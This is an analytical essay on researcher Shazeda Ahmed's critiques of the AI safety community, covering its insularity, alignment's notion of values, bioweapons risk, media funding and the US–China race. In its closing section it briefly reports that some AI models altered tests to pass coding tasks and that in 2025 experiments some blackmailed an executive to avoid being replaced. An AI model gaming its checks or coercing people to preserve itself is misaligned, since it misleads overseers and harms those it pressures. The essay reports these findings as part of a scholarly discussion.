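For the second Princeton project, Ahmed and her colleagues asked people working in alignment what they did every day and how they knew they were making progress. By the time she spoke with Overthink, Ahmed described the study as finished, and in May 2024 she told Hendrix that she and her colleagues had more pieces forthcoming.

She said most of the people she had interviewed were "very earnest", and that not all of them were effective altruists or longtermists. They had joined for different reasons, often because they wanted somewhere to discuss these ideas without stigma. She doubted that the field could easily point to specific successes, because it defined safety so loosely, but she credited it with some limited technical fixes, such as work on marking a language model's output so that readers can tell a machine wrote it.

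Ahmed found that people's motives were mixed, which complicates the article's claim that they share values. She has tried to explain this using the researcher Mollie Gleiberman's distinction between "public" effective altruism, with causes such as animal welfare and pandemic prevention, and a "core" concerned with more contestable ideas, including the danger that AI could kill everyone. Ahmed wonders how many people know about this distinction when they join.

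### The special issue and the article's reception

The article appeared in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (2024), a special issue of First Monday with seven contributions. Its editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, both worked at Data & Society, a research institute in New York. After a conference rejected a paper by Burrell, she asked around for other work on power in AI that had not found a publisher. In the abstract of their *Introduction for the special issue* (2024), the editors argue that the "power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists" limit what researchers can say in mainstream computer science publications.

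The contributors reviewed one another's papers. Metcalf told Hendrix that the editors had first asked contributors for any earlier reviews of their papers and had thought hard about how to make the process supportive. Many of the earlier reviewers had complained that the papers explicitly discussed power, seemed too negative about the computing community or generalised too much about people. Metcalf rejected these complaints and described the papers as empirical work based on history and sociological evidence.

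This arrangement may have protected good work from reviewers who disliked its subject. But authors who share a theme and the experience of rejection are less likely to challenge that theme's premises. The complaint about generalising is also serious, because the article's main claim is that several overlapping groups form one community. It's also a little awkward that Ahmed criticises AI safety researchers for relying on one another's unreviewed work.

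Outside the special issue, scholars have mostly used the article as a description of the field. *Contesting AI Safety*, published by Tech Policy Press in September 2024, drew on it to explain the culture behind much AI research and policymaking, and the philosophical paper *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) cites it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes rules for the field, such as mandatory public sharing of research materials, to remedy the insularity that Ahmed and her colleagues described. Ahmed also told Overthink that their work had partly inspired Washington Post reporting on AI safety groups at universities.

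The community itself showed little interest in the paper. A reader posted the abstract and introduction on LessWrong, one of its main forums, where the post received three comments. One commenter found the text hard to read and could not identify the main point. The poster explained that it was someone else's paper, and the third comment was about formatting.

### One community?

Ahmed and her co-authors write that the groups drawn together by these ideas form "one coherent 'epistemic community'", which Ahmed has described as insular.

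The largest body of evidence on insularity comes from Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They collected more than 102,000 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 on safety or ethics. They then mapped who had written papers with whom, leaving out authors with only one paper, and found that 83.1 per cent of co-authorship ties joined two people in the same field. When they shuffled the field labels at random, chance could not explain the pattern. The links between the two fields were fragile, because 5 per cent of the papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of them.

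The divide between safety and ethics is probably less sharp than the main figure suggests. Of ties involving a safety author, 73.5 per cent were with another safety author; for ethics, the share was 68.2 per cent. For every 100 ties across the divide, this implies about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of 591 ties, or 83.1 per cent, were within a field. This calculation requires every author to belong to one field or the other. But 51 per cent of authors with two or more papers had used terms from both, so Roytburg and Miller seem to have assigned these people to the closer field or left out their ties.

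Roytburg and Miller also found that the division runs both ways. Safety and ethics research were about equally closed by authorship, and ethics was more closed than safety, at 61.6 per cent against 46.5, when they linked papers that shared authors. Their safety category is broader than Ahmed's community, since it includes technical work on robustness by people who may have no connection to effective altruism. It also leaves out preprints and forum posts, where Ahmed found much of the community's activity. The study therefore supports the claim that safety and ethics research are separate, but it can't show that people on the safety side agree with one another.

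Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* comes closer to Ahmed's point. It describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, which freed them from academia's burdens but perhaps lost them some of its strengths. It also notes that a university could still afford to train a language model less than a decade ago. So part of the move away from universities reflects the cost of AI research in general, which has little to do with effective altruism.

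The evidence for internal disagreement is more limited but more direct. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), published by the research organisation FAR AI, an interviewer asked 17 AI safety experts how human-level AI would arrive, what might go wrong and what the community should do. Many gave the traditional answer that the main threat was a takeover by misaligned AI. But the interviewer found more opposition to the standard views than expected and concluded that the field was more divided on important questions than an outsider might think.

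This doesn't refute Ahmed, because her definition requires shared values and methods but allows different conclusions. Particle physicists can disagree about what lies beyond their current theory and still belong to one epistemic culture. It does count against the stronger reading of the article in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, as a warning about a "monoculture".

Scholars also disagree about who belongs to the AI safety community. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss a definition they call the Safety Conception, on which research counts as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. They argue that this conflicts with how AI safety researchers and organisations talk about their own field. Under this definition, someone who studies wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition works on AI safety, and the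 field is far too varied to be one community. Ahmed avoids the problem by studying people who apply the term to themselves, and she points out that others were working on biased AI long before this community existed. Her conclusions therefore apply only to that narrower group, and a reader who takes "AI safety" in the broad sense will think they cover much more.

An article by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres in the same special issue has drawn a similar objection. They grouped transhumanism, effective altruism, longtermism and four other movements under the acronym TESCREAL, which Ahmed has also used. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, describes it as a label for a loosely connected group of beliefs and questions whether it is informative. This criticism applies less to Ahmed and her colleagues because they based their case on the groups' shared institutions and practices, while Gebru and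 Torres relied more on the history of ideas.

The field has also changed since 2022. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a study of the field's funding and research, found that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, as public institutes in Britain, Canada, Australia and elsewhere began to fund what had been a "one-donor field". *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociology paper from August 2026, treats AI safety as a space between fields, held together by researchers with mixed credentials who connect universities with companies. Ahmed can reasonably see this as the spread she predicted, though a community that depends on governments, companies and universities is harder to call insular.

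### How a belief spreads and whether it is true

According to the article's abstract, understanding this culture is crucial to evaluating the community's claims. This is only partly true. Scholars in STS usually try to explain true and false beliefs in the same way, so an account of how people came to believe something doesn't establish whether they are right. Biologists who predict protein structures also have a culture, with its own contests and prestige, but that doesn't make the structures less real. Similarly, a student who came to fear AGI through a reading group and a job board might still be right to fear it.

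How a belief spreads affects how much others should trust the people who hold it. Agreement among a hundred researchers is good evidence if they reached their conclusion separately, but much weaker evidence if they read the same three books and took grants from the same fund. Some people inside the community share this worry. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that recruiters for the field have an incentive not to worry too much about whether their arguments are solid, and that many of them are not experts in AI safety or machine learning.

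Ahmed's research is useful to policymakers who cannot assess the technical arguments and have to decide whom to believe. RegNet's *AI governance and epistemic community theory*, the summary of a presentation at the Australian National University, proposes a refined version of the theory of epistemic communities to help policymakers decide when to defer to experts. The speaker also argues that policymakers have decisive reason, based on expected value, to assume that the researchers who fear superintelligent AI are broadly correct. On this view, the possible loss is so great that even a doubtful warning deserves action. Evidence that these researchers form a closed community would lower the probability that they are right, but only a large drop would change the decision.

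When Ahmed first presented the article at Princeton, Molly Crockett asked whether the AI safety community had disclosure rules like those for research funded by the tobacco industry. Ahmed said that she and her colleagues had found the opposite, including forum posts that advised people to play down a project's connection to effective altruism. If funders and researchers hide such links, an outsider can't tell whether two reports that agree are independent.

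In interviews, Ahmed sometimes makes claims that this kind of research can't establish. She told Overthink that established institutions "so quickly fell for this hype", which assumes that the community's fears are exaggerated. Settling whether they are requires evidence about AI systems themselves. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI* examines one source of that evidence, the experiments in which safety researchers try to make speculative risks from rogue AI tangible, for instance by stress-testing models.

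## UCLA and her public arguments about AI safety, 2023–2026

By April 2024 Ahmed was a Chancellor's Postdoctoral Fellow at UCLA's Center on Race and Digital Justice. She still held the fellowship in May 2025, according to the Science & Justice Research Center's notice for her talk at UC Santa Cruz, *Shazeda Ahmed on Artificial Intelligence (Re)Invents Itself* (2025). She then became a postdoctoral scholar at DataX, a UCLA initiative on data justice, probably by spring 2026. She was still at UCLA that August, when Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) released *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*.

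Ahmed's mentors at UCLA are Safiya Noble, known for her research on racism in search engines, the technology law scholar Julia Powles and the anthropologist Chris Kelty. Ahmed told UCLA DataX that she wants her work to be a mix of Quinn Slobodian's and Lucy Suchman's. Slobodian, a historian, traces how ideas linking IQ, eugenics, money and borders survive through networks of people. Suchman questions the assumptions behind technologies and sees "AI" as largely a marketing term that helped its creators raise money. Suchman once improved one of Ahmed's questions by asking why people keep comparing AI with human thought when they understand neither very well. Ahmed now tries to answer that politically, by looking at who likes the comparison and what they build on it. Diana Forsythe's studies of people who build AI have also remained a model for her.

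Ahmed had already shown an interest like Slobodian's in 2024, when she told Overthink that the building of the AI safety field had parallels with race science, whose supporters created journals to make a contested subject look legitimate. The parallel is weak evidence against the field, because the founders of almost every discipline, including STS, started journals.

At DataX she taught an undergraduate course called Critical AI Studies in Global Perspective, meant to challenge American assumptions that technology works the same way everywhere. She would also like to teach AI through wildfire technology, covering fire prevention, insurance calculations and Indigenous land management. She thinks governments should consult experts on the social side of AI at least as readily as technical experts.

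### Whose values?

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* examines what alignment researchers mean by "human values". Three of its six authors work at Google companies. Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist at Trinity College Dublin, was leading the project when Ahmed presented it in October 2025, according to TU Delft's *Destabilize AI Seminar* (2025).

Smart and colleagues started from four influential papers on training AI systems with human feedback. They collected 576 papers that cited these four and kept the 94 that dealt seriously with value alignment. Two people then read each paper and answered 13 questions about it. They found that 79 per cent of the papers neither defined nor described values, though 90 per cent treated values as measurable. Most used preferences instead. In a typical experiment, a rater sees two answers from a model and picks one, and the researchers train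 the model to give more answers like it. Only 9 per cent of the papers referred to a specific group of people whose values the model should follow. Some researchers had replaced the human raters with other language models, a trend Smart and colleagues call "alignment without humans".

They give a practical reason to care. The European Parliament chose models from Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, to provide access to its archives. It relied on Anthropic's claim that its training method was value-aligned, which nobody had independently evaluated.

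The percentages are less reliable than they appear. The authors report average agreement between readers of around 85 per cent, but the fifteen figures in their table average about 70. Readers agreed 75 per cent of the time on whether a paper defined value at all, but two people who each answered "no" at random to 79 per cent of the papers would agree about 67 per cent of the time. The choice of starting papers also favours the result, because researchers who cite work on human feedback will usually be working with preferences.

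Some alignment researchers had been modest about their aims. In one of the four starting papers, a team at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote that its method aligned the model with a specific group, mostly its labellers and researchers, and not with human values in general. An engineer can make a model follow instructions without having a theory of value. The criticism applies more strongly to companies that sell such a model as aligned with "human values".

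Ahmed's own study of alignment researchers at work, which draws on the interviews she began at Princeton, was still in progress in October 2025.

### Policymakers' time

Ahmed argues that speculative risks draw attention away from harms that people already suffer. She told Hendrix in May 2024 that the "manufactured urgency" of AI safety was leading politicians towards policies that might change nothing. She would rather they spent their limited time on problems for which researchers have proposed solutions that a government can test. Hendrix recalled that Senator Chuck Schumer had gone round the room at a forum on AI asking people to estimate the probability of doom.

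Her main example is bioweapons. She says instructions for making them have been online since the internet began, and an attacker would still need a laboratory and materials, which a chatbot can't supply. She credits the same point to Noble and to the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write about exaggerated claims for AI. She thought President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which invoked the Defense Production Act, had drawn effort away from more ordinary regulation.

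Later evaluations have made Ahmed's bioweapons argument harder to defend. In 2025, both Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice cause biological harm. Neither company showed that a novice could finish a weapon this way, so the physical obstacles remain. But Ahmed's argument covers information and materials, not skill, and a model can answer a beginner's questions in a way that a document can't.

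Safeguards also vary between models. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites an independent assessment in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons far less often than American models. Refusal rates measure how readily a model answers, but they provide little evidence of how useful its answers would be. In 2024, Ahmed had similarly told Overthink that some open models would help with crimes that ChatGPT was trained not to help with.

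The claim that one set of risks crowds out the other is common, and philosophers assess it as the "Distraction Argument" in *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (2026). The evidence for it is thin. Biden's order also had sections on civil rights, workers and consumers, and President Trump revoked all of it on his first day in office. AlphaGalileo's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes a study in which Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that people stayed alert to present harms even after apocalyptic warnings. But people can worry about both sets of risks more easily than a legislature can find time for both, so the study doesn't settle the matter. Better evidence would be a bill on hiring software or facial recognition that stalled while legislators discussed extinction, and Ahmed gives no such example in these interviews.

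She has more support for calling the risks speculative. Human-IST's *AI going rogue?* (2026) summarises Jascha Bareis and his team's review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found that the literature was fragmented and that its bold claims were often unsubstantiated.

### Money and the news

Ahmed told UCLA DataX that philanthropists pay to place journalists in major newsrooms. She said some of these journalists arrive with the AI safety community's assumptions and may be "laundering that ideology through major media". She added that "something like a fifth" of those on TIME's recent lists of the 100 most influential people in AI come from the AI safety field.

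She did not say whom she had counted, and the total depends heavily on whether the heads of AI companies are considered part of the community. TIME's first list, in 2023, also included prominent critics of the community, among them Birhane, Timnit Gebru and Meredith Whittaker. The list is also questionable evidence of distortion because it ranks influence. Ahmed's own research describes a small community that became very influential, so a fifth might be about right. Her worry that readers will mistake influence for scientific consensus is more persuasive.

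She says the view that this coverage misrepresents the field comes from her colleague Klaudia Jaźwińska and is based on their recent research. They do not appear to have published that research yet. Jaźwińska's 2026 articles for Columbia Journalism Review are about other subjects, such as publishers' deals with AI companies.

Some evidence comes from the community itself. *Why Talk to Journalists*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says it is "pretty easy to steer articles", since one quotation can connect a story to existential risk when the reporter would not have made the link. The post also urges readers to say only true things, and warns that if they stay silent, company publicists will shape the coverage. Advocates also pay for attention. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the campaign group ControlAI got just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube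 channel in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration with a YouTube creator got 1.6 million.

The case for funding AI journalism is that the subject is technical and few newsrooms can afford specialists. People worried about present harms also accept this case. Knight Science Journalism Program (2026) describes two journalists who work with the Pulitzer Center's AI Accountability Network. One covers AI in policing, schools and government, and the other has trained newsrooms on several continents. If outside support is acceptable for their work, Ahmed's objection has to be about how funders choose journalists and whether readers know who is paying.

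The journalist Yi-Ling Liu wrote *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* for Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving also funds the centre where Liu is a resident journalist. Liu disclosed both facts in the article and named Open Philanthropy among the groups that seem to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking on China. A funder can still influence coverage by choosing whom to support, but in this case the journalist was free to criticise it.

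### The race with China

Ahmed uses the phrase "technological jingoism" for the American habit of treating technological and economic questions as security questions. She told Overthink that the AI safety community was "fully bought into" it. By her account, its members say that even if AGI goes badly, it would be better coming from the United States than from China, and they ignore authoritarian tendencies in democracies. Computer Says Maybe went further in its summary of her episode, describing much of the field as rooted in anti-China sentiment, though that wording is the podcast's.

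Anthropic's paper of May 2026 fits her description well. In it, the company argues that democracies must lead in AI because the Chinese Communist Party could use the technology for repression and military advantage. Anthropic wants the US government to tighten chip export controls and stop Chinese companies from copying American models, so that the United States and its allies have a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. The company would benefit commercially from both measures. It also has close links with Open Philanthropy, whose founder joined Anthropic in 2025.

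The paper warns that the word "race" wrongly implies a finish line, and it supports safety talks with Chinese experts. It also makes a safety argument for the lead, which is that closely matched companies will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly.

Other people who worry about advanced AI reject the race narrative. Liu based the Transformer article on a forthcoming paper written with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell. Hashim edits Transformer, and Ó hÉigeartaigh studies the risks of frontier AI at Cambridge. Liu points out that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, never mentions AGI, and that Beijing has not concentrated the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would require. Ó hÉigeartaigh makes the same case in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*. He calls the story of a race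 to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling.

Ahmed reports something similar from her visits. She asks people in China whether they feel they are in an arms race with the United States, and they often say no.

So "fully bought in" describes some of the community's most powerful members, but not the whole community. The narrative has also hurt the community's causes. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill to require safety testing of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI".

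The main disagreement between Anthropic and Ó hÉigeartaigh is that Anthropic thinks a long American lead would leave time for caution, while Ó hÉigeartaigh fears that talk of a race will start one. The evidence on China's intentions is mixed. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, but their companies invest far less than their American rivals. Part of Anthropic's case holds even if Beijing has no interest in AGI, since the Chinese military is already buying DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

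### Disclosure

Ahmed's fourth argument is for disclosure, and it follows from the forum posts that played down links to effective altruism. She told Hendrix that the field needs "more classic accountability measures", and that disclosure would show how some voices crowd out others. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the special issue that included her article, said in the same discussion that effective altruist and longtermist nonprofits spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress. Money and placements are the obvious things to disclose, since a legislator who takes advice from such a fellow has a good reason to know who pays the fellow's salary.

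Beliefs are harder to disclose than funding. Some members reject the label of effective altruist, so a rule requiring people to declare an affiliation would produce arguments about who counts. It could also encourage readers to dismiss a sound paper because of its author's affiliation. Liu's note in Transformer avoids both problems by naming the funder and what it funds. The code of conduct in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* would help outsiders check results but would not reveal ties to effective altruism.

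### What she grants, and the three-to-five-year question

Ahmed is less hostile to the people she studies than some of these arguments suggest. She finds most of her interviewees earnest and some of their technical fixes useful, though she wonders why ordinary work on a company's product needs a heroic story about saving humanity. She agreed with a friend who moves between believers and sceptics, who told her that things could "get really weird really soon" and that part of the community's work was worth keeping.

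When Overthink asked whether she was a doomer, Ahmed said none of the existing labels fitted her. She doesn't describe her work as AI ethics either, and has never understood why people treat ethics and safety as opposites. In *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, McQue (2026) likewise describes a range of competing voices and ideologies where others see two sides.

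In the same interview, Ahmed wondered what people who expected disaster or utopia within three to five years would say once that time had passed, and whether they would have "some new excuse". The episode came out on 9 April 2024, so those deadlines fall between April 2027 and April 2029. By December 2026 neither disaster nor utopia had arrived, but it was too early to call the forecasts wrong.

AI has progressed faster than many forecasters expected. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, superforecasters (people with strong records in prediction) thought an AI system was very unlikely to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI experts also thought it unlikely, though less so. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores.

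This counts against part of what Ahmed said in 2024, when she called the public release of ChatGPT a marketing stunt and cited the computer scientist Deborah Raji on the "fallacy of functionality", the mistake of assuming that a system does what its makers advertise. But an Olympiad score measures ability, not danger, so a forecaster who was right about AI's progress in mathematics could still be wrong about extinction.

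Her question also has a flaw, because if nothing terrible has happened by 2029, sceptics will say the fears were exaggerated and safety researchers can say their precautions worked. Ahmed's other question is more useful. She wants journalists to ask the field's leading figures what we stand to lose if they are wrong, and her own answer is money, resources, time and careers. The same question applies to people who dismiss the risk, and we could lose more if they are wrong.

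In September 2026, UW News' *Q&A* (2026) described a new wave of political and societal fear about AI. Tests of AI models give more direct evidence of danger. Some models have cheated on coding tasks by altering the tests meant to check their work. In experiments Anthropic published in 2025, models from several companies handled email at a fictional firm, and some blackmailed an executive to stop the firm from replacing them. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid being replaced.

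Given these results, misalignment is no longer "fully speculative", the phrase Ahmed used for the risks in 2024. The cheating also fits her preference for problems with testable solutions, since engineers can count how often a model cheats and check whether a fix works. The results are much less informative about extinction. To cause extinction, a model would have to pursue a goal incompatible with human survival, keep people from stopping it and have the means to succeed. The blackmailing models acted to keep people from stopping them, but only in a fictional company, where they had no real power.
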